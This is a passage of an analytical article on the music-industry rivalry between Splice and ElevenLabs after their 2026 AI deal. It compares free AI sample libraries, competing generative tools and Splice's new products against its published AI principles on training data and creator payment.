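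FL Studio therefore offers ElevenLabs a much larger audience, but only some of those people pay for sounds. The trial also brings FL Studio users to ElevenLabs' own platform, where they may become its customers when the free months end. Splice subscribers presumably remain Splice's customers, and ElevenLabs earns money as a supplier. ElevenLabs can do both at once, and in August it also began offering loops directly to producers.

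### The free Sounds library

ElevenLabs launched Sounds on 13 August 2026, 86 days after it announced the Splice deal. Sounds is a library in ElevenMusic of AI-generated drum loops, bass loops, vocal chops (short pieces of singing) and other sounds. In *Sounds on ElevenMusic*, Mulliner told producers and creators that they could explore the library "without needing to buy sample packs", which are Splice's main product.

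A user who can't find the right sound can describe it and generate a new one, with some free generations each day. The result then joins the public library for everyone else to use.

| | Splice | Sounds on ElevenMusic |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $12.99 a month, billed yearly, for about 100 downloads, or $19.99 a month for about 200 | Free with an ElevenMusic account |
| Origin of the sounds | Recorded or programmed by people and licensed to Splice | Generated by AI, partly from users' descriptions |
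| Size | More than 3 million | Not published, but grows with each generation |
| Payment to creators | A credit for each download, and another for each variation | None mentioned |

The companies' terms of use are harder to compare than their prices. Splice's licence covers use in any song. ElevenLabs invites people to use its sounds in their music, but commercial rights in ElevenMusic vary by plan, so someone on a free account should check them before releasing a song.

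Splice may not keep its lead in library size. If 10,000 people each generated five sounds a day, Sounds would add 3 million in 60 days. That rate is hypothetical because ElevenLabs has not published usage figures, but its users had already made more than 8 million songs with the first music model. A library that accepts every result will also contain many failures and near-duplicates. Splice selects its recordings and offers search tools that help people find one that fits, which may matter more to a producer with a deadline than a larger library.

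Sharing every result means a stranger could download a bass line the day after a producer generated it for a particular song. Splice's ordinary samples have the same drawback, though Variations could reduce it.

The libraries differ most on payment. When someone downloads a drum loop from Sounds, there is no sales revenue to share, and Mulliner's launch post doesn't mention paying the person who wrote the prompt or the musicians whose recordings trained the model for downloads. Those musicians may be paid under ElevenLabs' licences.

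ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace* describes a separate library where users can sell licences for songs they have generated and receive part of the price. ElevenLabs could run a similar scheme for loops, but it would have to charge for them.

### Different users, or a supplier undercutting its customer?

ElevenLabs could argue that the two libraries serve different people. White, who leads growth for ElevenMusic, calls the product a consumer app for "musicians, hobbyists, and anyone with a song idea". Many of those people would never have subscribed to Splice. A professional might gladly pay Splice $12.99 a month for reliable recordings available inside a DAW. The limits of the music models also help Splice, because a loop that drifts by 1% is of little use in a session, even if it is cheap.

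But the boundary is not that clear. Splice wants beginners as well as professionals. Srivastava said in 2023 that its matching tools could serve both, and mentioned that her daughter was "just playing around" with them. ElevenLabs also pitched Sounds to producers. Mulliner's examples are a vocal chop to start an idea, drums to build around and a bass loop to complete a track, all of which people commonly look for on Splice. Someone with only a song idea can generate the whole song in ElevenMusic and has less need for a separate bass loop.

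Splice could lose subscribers who need only a few loops a month. They get much less for their money than the average subscriber, so they would have the strongest reason to try a free library. Splice's users downloaded nearly 350 million samples in 2024. If its 600,000 paying subscribers accounted for all of them, each downloaded an average of about 49 a month, less than half the allowance of the $12.99 plan now on sale.

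ElevenLabs' rules for its own customers also fit the second reading. Until 21 November 2025, ElevenLabs allowed customers on its Starter to Business plans to distribute music libraries of up to 100 outputs. It now bans such libraries regardless of size, which prevents most customers from using its models to build the kind of library that ElevenLabs itself gives away. ElevenLabs may have had other reasons for the change, such as its agreements with rightsholders.

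The two companies are competing for some of the same producers. It is unclear whether Splice has lost any, because neither company has published figures on cancellations or on how many people use Sounds. Splice was already competing with ElevenLabs, its supplier, when it signed the deal. It had bought a voice-cloning company four months earlier, and voice cloning is one of the products ElevenLabs became known for. Each has since moved closer to the other's business, Splice by launching its own DAW and ElevenLabs by adding more editing tools to ElevenMusic.

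ElevenLabs has the stronger position in this rivalry. It can afford to give away loops because they may attract people to its $9.99 Pro plan, and most of its revenue comes from its other businesses. Splice can't make its samples free without finding another way to pay the people who recorded them. But Splice doesn't appear to have promised to use only ElevenLabs' models, and other companies now sell the same kind of technology.

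### Rivals inside the DAW

ILLUGEN, made by the audio software company Waves, is one of the most direct rivals to a Splice and ElevenLabs tool. It generates loops, vocals, single hits and sound effects from a written description. Waves announced version 2.5 on 6 November 2026, according to *Waves and Steinberg collaborate to bring ILLUGEN 2.5 sample creation* (2026). That version added a plugin for all DAWs and a closer connection to Cubase 16, Steinberg's DAW.

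In Cubase, ILLUGEN takes the tempo from the project's timeline and matches the project's key. It also fits each loop to the project's locators, the two markers that show where a passage starts and ends, so the producer doesn't have to calculate the loop's length as a developer using ElevenLabs' API would. If the producer changes the arrangement, ILLUGEN follows the new settings. A double-click places the finished sound on its own track.

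These details come from a press release reproduced in Sonicstate's *Waves Releases ILLUGEN 2.5* (2026), which includes no test of whether the drums keep to the requested tempo. Still, Waves had this working in a DAW within six months of the Splice announcement. New users get a free month, and Cubase 16 users get two more.

Suno, which became known for complete songs, now also offers producers its own workspace, Suno Studio. Suno's *Start making music for free*, from when v5.5 was its best model, lists Studio as part of a $24 monthly plan. Subscribers can separate a song into parts, add new vocals or instruments to an existing song, and generate up to 2,000 songs a month.

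At full use, a Suno song costs 1.2 cents, about a tenth of the price of a Splice credit. This comparison favors Suno, since a producer may reject dozens of songs before finding a usable drum part, and then has to separate it from the rest of the song. But at 1.2 cents each, a producer can discard many songs for little money.

Suno has also weakened the argument for choosing ElevenLabs because its training music is licensed. In September 2026, Suno released a model trained on licensed songs from Warner and BMG, as ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) reported. Suno still faced lawsuits over its earlier training.

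Output, another music software company, takes an approach closer to Splice's. Output's Pack Generator combines generative AI with samples from real musicians, according to Sound On Sound. Users type a description, optionally set the key and tempo, and listen to previews. Output says it did not train the tool on copyrighted material.

Splice therefore can't rely on human recordings alone to set its AI tools apart. Its promise to pay the original creator again when someone uses a variation distinguishes them more, but it has to recover that cost from subscribers who can now get AI-made loops for free.

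## What has Splice released since, and does it keep to the limits it set?

Splice promised tools built on ElevenLabs' models for "later this year". By 5 December 2026, it had added Variations to Ableton Live and launched its own DAW, but the accounts of those releases don't mention ElevenLabs. Splice had set limits on its use of AI in the spring of 2025, a year before the deal, and both the deal and the DAW raise the question of whether it is keeping to them.

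### What came out, and when

| Date in 2026 | Release | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Connector for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | Finds and layers existing samples to match a written request |
| By 6 August | Variations in Ableton Live 12.4 and later | Makes five new versions of a chosen sample |
| Early November | Splice Create, a DAW, in beta for Mac | Follows spoken or typed commands, varies samples, splits recordings into stems and generates notes |
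| By 16 November | Drum Pads in the Sounds plugin, for building drum kits from Splice samples | None described |

Splice's connector for Claude came out three weeks before the ElevenLabs deal, but it shows how Splice handles written prompts. It uses MCP, which Splice (2026) describes as an open protocol for connecting tools. According to Splice's guide, a user can ask Claude for a "dark lo-fi guitar loop around 80 BPM" and get matching samples from the catalogue, or describe a mood and get a Stack with drums, bass and keys. Anthropic's *Splice*, the connector's page in Claude's directory, lists five functions. They search for sounds, build Stacks in two ways, share them and download files, but none generates new audio.

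Variations works in Ableton Live much as it does in the Sounds plugin, according to Splice's *How to use Variations in Ableton 12.4+*. Splice's panel in Ableton labels every version with its tempo and key and keeps it in a "Created" tab. Producers can rate each version, which helps Splice improve the tool.

Magic Fit seems to have missed the summer 2026 release date given in the April press release, which is quoted in Rekkerd's *Splice extends its creator compensation model with new generative AI tools*. On 7 September, Splice's history of its products listed only Variations and Craft for the year. By mid-November, Splice had added Drum Pads to its guide to the Sounds plugin, but not Magic Fit, and Synthtopia's description of Splice Create doesn't mention Magic Fit either. Splice may have released it under another name or moved part of it into other products. For example, Create can search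 for samples that fit a project's tempo, key and harmony, though Magic Fit was supposed to change sounds that don't already fit.

In June, Splice's *The future of music is ours for the making* listed four tools as "in the lab". The list was out of date, because one of them, Variations, had already been public for two months. Another, Play, turned a sound into a playable instrument and was probably an early version of Craft. Transform combined the tone of one loop with the structure of another, so Splice would have two creators to pay for one result. The fourth was an AI assistant that gave creative and technical advice.

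### Splice Create

That assistant probably became Rheo, the assistant in Splice Create. Rheo helps users choose sounds, learn production techniques and operate the program, taking into account what they are working on. Synthtopia reported on 7 November that users can also type or speak commands, such as telling Create to group the drum tracks or apply an effect. A tutorial system called Point Mode guides beginners around the screen step by step.

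Create combines Splice's catalogue with the instruments from INSTRUMENT and accepts other companies' plugins. Its AI tools can make variations of a sample, split a recording into stems and turn recorded audio into MIDI notes. Create can also generate MIDI drum patterns, melodies, basslines and chord progressions. A producer might generate a bassline, lower one note, then try the result on a synthesiser and a double bass.

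Splice charges an introductory price of $9.99 a month for Create Pro and plans Windows and web versions. Synthtopia doesn't report the later price or how many sample downloads the subscription includes. Create Pro costs less than the $12.99 Sounds plan, so if it includes a similar number of downloads, Splice will have less money per download to share with creators.

The name is confusing because Splice already had a feature called Create, which builds Stacks by finding samples that go together. Splice brought that feature to all subscribers on desktop and the web in October 2023, with a phone version to follow, according to Rekkerd. When Srivastava mentions Create in her 2025 interview, she means this feature, not the DAW.

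### Which products use ElevenLabs' models?

None of these releases is linked to ElevenLabs in Splice's guides to the Sounds plugin and the Ableton version of Variations, its product history or Synthtopia's article about the DAW. AI Musicpreneur reported in May that Splice would put the models in Variations, Craft and Magic Fit, but none of these later sources confirms it.

There is slight evidence that Variations still runs on something other than an ElevenLabs model. Splice launched it more than six weeks before the deal and said at the time that it was "trained on licensed, royalty-free content". The plugin guide still used that phrase in November. The phrase fits a sample library better than the label and publisher catalogues that ElevenLabs has licensed. However, Splice could have changed the model without updating the guide, and ElevenLabs trained its first model on production music,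 which companies often license royalty-free.

It is also hard to tell from Create's features whether ElevenLabs supplies any of its technology. Create has stem separation, but both ElevenLabs and Suno offer that, so it doesn't identify the supplier. Create's composing tools produce notes, while the music models in ElevenLabs' public documentation produce audio. Splice could still use those models elsewhere in the program, or in a product it hasn't released yet.

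Splice gave the partnership little prominence on its own blog. On 6 June, 18 days after the announcement, the blog's news column had nothing about ElevenLabs, and its newest items were about the Claude connector and the Sounds plugin. The connector is hardly a fair comparison, though, because people use it inside Claude, so Splice could not promote it without naming Claude.

In its AI principles, published in May 2025, Splice promised to be "straight with you about where and how AI shows up". It tells users which features use AI but says much less about how they work. The plugin guide doesn't name the model behind Variations or the company that trained it. Splice has not kept its promise if any of these products already runs an ElevenLabs model; otherwise, it has nothing to disclose about ElevenLabs until the joint tools come out.

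### Push-button songs

Srivastava set out several other limits in her March 2025 interview with Patel for The Verge. Patel asked if Splice was heading towards a tool that would produce a country song on request. "That's totally not what we're trying to do," she replied. She said some users had found even the 2023 version of Create too easy, and had told Splice it felt like cheating and asked for more controls.

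Srivastava cared most about what musicians could do with the AI's output. They had to be able to edit it, change one part or turn a sample into something else. Splice Create meets that standard because it produces audio and notes that users can edit. Synthtopia describes it as a way to develop skills while making music, rather than just a generator of finished tracks.

But Create can generate notes for drums, bass, chords and melody, which are most of what an instrumental song needs. The user still has to ask for the parts, choose the instruments and arrange the song. Splice could automate those steps without changing much else, so this limit will last only as long as the company leaves them to the user.

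Patel asked whether Splice would keep to its values if its data showed that people wanted to press a button and get a song. Srivastava said it depended on which people the company listened to, and that it listened to those who loved the process of making music. But a DAW with step-by-step lessons should also attract beginners, who may be happier to let the software do the work. The deal with ElevenLabs, whose models can already make a complete song from a one-sentence prompt, adds another temptation. Splice would have to leave that ability out of its tools to keep its word.

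### AI-generated samples in the library

When Patel asked if Splice allowed AI-generated samples in its library, Srivastava answered, "We do not," but her explanation was less strict. She guaranteed that Splice wouldn't accept sounds from someone who had built an algorithm to produce them in bulk for the mass market, but said it would accept work from an artist who used AI tools to make something they cared about.

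Patel said he didn't know how to write that distinction as a rule Splice could enforce consistently. He also argued that a sound good enough for a record label to release should be good enough for a sample library. Srivastava replied that Splice knows its suppliers personally and discusses their tools and artistic aims with them. She gave the example of a Japanese potter who makes percussion instruments by hand and records them. She thought it was easy enough to tell someone with a vision from someone who had typed "a bunch of prompts".

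Patel's objection is convincing. Two people could submit identical drum loops made with the same model, and Splice might accept one and reject the other because of what each person intended. Knowing suppliers personally would help Splice judge their intent, but judging intent doesn't limit how much AI a sample may contain. Splice says in its plugin guide that all its samples are human-made, presumably including some that musicians made with AI's help.

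The new releases seem to follow the rule as Srivastava explained it. In Ableton, variations go into the user's "Created" tab, and Splice's guide doesn't mention adding them to the public catalogue. By contrast, everything users generate in ElevenLabs' free Sounds library becomes available to everyone else.

### Competing with Pro Tools

Splice launched a DAW twenty months after Srivastava told Patel that she didn't think Splice would compete directly with Pro Tools, which she said had its place. She was equally firm that Splice wouldn't replace Studio One, another DAW.

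She was answering a question about her expectations, so this was a forecast, not a promise to customers. It could still be partly right. Create is a beta for one type of computer, and users can export audio from it to finish a song elsewhere. Nothing in Synthtopia's account suggests professional studios are Create's first audience. But someone who records, arranges and finishes a song in Create doesn't need another DAW.

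Splice's DAW partners have reason to care that it now makes the same kind of product as they do. Since version 2025.6, Pro Tools users have been able to browse Splice's library inside the program and use its AI to find samples that match a clip, Sound On Sound reported. Ableton Live and Studio One have similar links to Splice. Srivastava told Patel in 2025 that DAW makers cooperated well with Splice partly because they didn't want to build a similar sample library.

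She addressed this concern in the same interview, when Patel asked whether Splice wanted some of Pro Tools' and Logic's market share. She objected to the word "take" and said that it wasn't a zero-sum game and that Splice was expanding its part in the creative process. That may be true for a beginner who has never bought a DAW, but it is less persuasive for a producer who stops paying for one.

### Imitating artists' voices

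Patel also asked if Splice was letting people use artists' voices or soundalikes. "We're not," Srivastava said, explaining that users came to Splice to find their own sound. Ten months later, Splice bought Kits AI, whose technology can clone a singer's voice from a recording.

The purchase doesn't necessarily contradict what she said. Patel was asking about imitations of other people, but a singer can also clone their own voice, for example to record harmonies. Still, Splice now owns technology that could make those imitations, so whether it keeps to this limit depends on how it checks that a singer has agreed. Synthtopia's feature list for Create doesn't include voice cloning.

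### A human-made starting sound

Splice promises in its AI principles that "the starting point is always a human-made sound". A more specific statement about its early-access programme, reproduced in KVR Audio's *SPLICE latest to go AI*, says that every sound made with the tools then in testing would begin with a human-made Splice sample, and that each use would count as a licence and pay the original creators. It also says that for many customers the creative process begins with sound, "not with prompts or predefined parameters".

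Variations and Craft are both consistent with this promise because the user has to choose a sample first. The Claude connector is too, even though it starts with a prompt, because it only returns recordings from the catalogue.

Create's MIDI tools are harder to reconcile with Splice's principle. Even if a generated bassline is played on an instrument that Spitfire recorded, only the sound is human-made. If the software wrote the notes from a description or a few settings, the process did not start with a sound. Splice could argue that its principle covers audio and that notes are just instructions. But it also says on its website that "every tool we ship" starts with sounds made by real people, a claim that is hard to apply to a tool that writes melodies.

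The MIDI tools also affect creators' income. Splice sells human-written MIDI patterns for up to three credits each, and a subscriber who can generate a drum pattern has less reason to buy one. In the principles, Splice says it won't release anything that "chips away at the value of what human creativity is worth". Synthtopia doesn't report what Splice used to train the MIDI tools or whether anyone earns money when a subscriber uses them.

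A tool that made audio from text alone would break the promise more clearly, because the user would never choose a recording. Almost any music model learns from human recordings, probably including the one behind ILLUGEN. If Splice argued that such training was enough to keep the promise, the promise would no longer set it apart from the companies it criticises for starting with a model.

Splice could still let people type a description of the sound they want, then find a matching sample and rework it. The new sound would start from a human-made sample, so there would be a creator to pay. Splice's connector already finds samples that match a description, and Variations already turns samples into new sounds.

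Starting with a sample wouldn't guarantee that it had much effect on the result. At ElevenLabs' loosest reference setting, the model might keep little of the original. The sample's creator would still earn a credit, which is the more important half of the promise for most musicians, but "starts with" would then describe how Splice credits the sample better than how the result sounds.

A subscriber could also supply the starting sound by humming a tune into a phone. This would satisfy the principle as written, but not the stricter statement about beginning with a Splice sample, and nobody who contributed to Splice's catalogue would have a claim to payment.

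### Does the training rule cover a supplier?

"We only train on sounds we have the rights to use," Splice says in its principles. Read literally, this covers only training that Splice does itself. If Splice rented a model that ElevenLabs had trained, it would not break the rule, whatever sounds the model had learned from.

That reading would make the rule almost worthless, because Splice could avoid it by paying someone else to do the training. It also doesn't fit what Srivastava has said. She told Patel that anyone who uses content for training should have the rights to it, and that Splice belonged to a coalition of music companies that wanted clean training data. When Splice bought Kits, she stressed that Kits had trained its voice models on fully licensed data. Splice had not trained those models either, but she evidently thought the standard should apply to them.

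On the broader reading, ElevenLabs' models also have to meet the standard. ElevenLabs says it licensed its training music, although it didn't repeat that claim in its launch post for v2.5. Splice's public answer came in May, when Srivastava said the company was building responsible products "from the ground up". She didn't say what Splice had asked ElevenLabs about its training data, or whether the principles apply to suppliers.

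The payment rule has a similar gap. Splice promises that when "those sounds" contribute to AI features, the people behind them get paid. In context, the phrase refers to sounds that Splice itself has the right to train on. The promise therefore doesn't cover a drummer whose recording reached ElevenLabs through a distributor such as Believe, even if a Splice tool depends on a model trained on that recording. The drummer would have to rely on ElevenLabs' licences for payment.

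Splice has also made promises about its subscribers' music, but only for particular features. Its plugin guide says that Variations doesn't train on users' projects and that Splice won't train AI on loops uploaded to its search tool. Rheo responds to the context of a whole project, which is much more than a single loop. Synthtopia doesn't mention whether Splice has extended the same promise to Create.

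### Payment when nobody spends a credit

The Ableton release raises a more immediate problem for sample creators. In April, Splice introduced an extra credit for each downloaded variation, but in Ableton it applies to only some subscribers. People on Sounds+ and older Sounds plans spend a credit on each variation, while downloads of variations are "unmetered" on the Creator, Creator+ and Splice x Ableton Live plans.

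According to Splice's plugin guide, each variation a subscriber licenses "by spending a credit" contributes to the creator's payment. Downloading five variations of a guitar loop takes five credits on the Sounds+ plan but none on the Creator plan. If Splice applies the guide's wording strictly, the guitarist is paid for five more credits when the subscriber is on Sounds+, but gets nothing more when the subscriber is on Creator.

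Splice may instead count every download, including the unmetered ones, when it divides its subscription revenue. The guitarist would then earn something from both producers, but heavy use could lower the value of each download. Wieduwilt warned of this when Variations launched. Splice's guide to the Ableton feature covers licences for the user, but not payment to the creator.

This matters for the ElevenLabs tools because Splice has not yet announced how it will charge for them. RightsTech's summary of the deal says that Splice would pay the original sample creators "with every use". Variations launched with a payment rule close to that, but within about four months Splice released a version that some subscribers could use without spending a credit.
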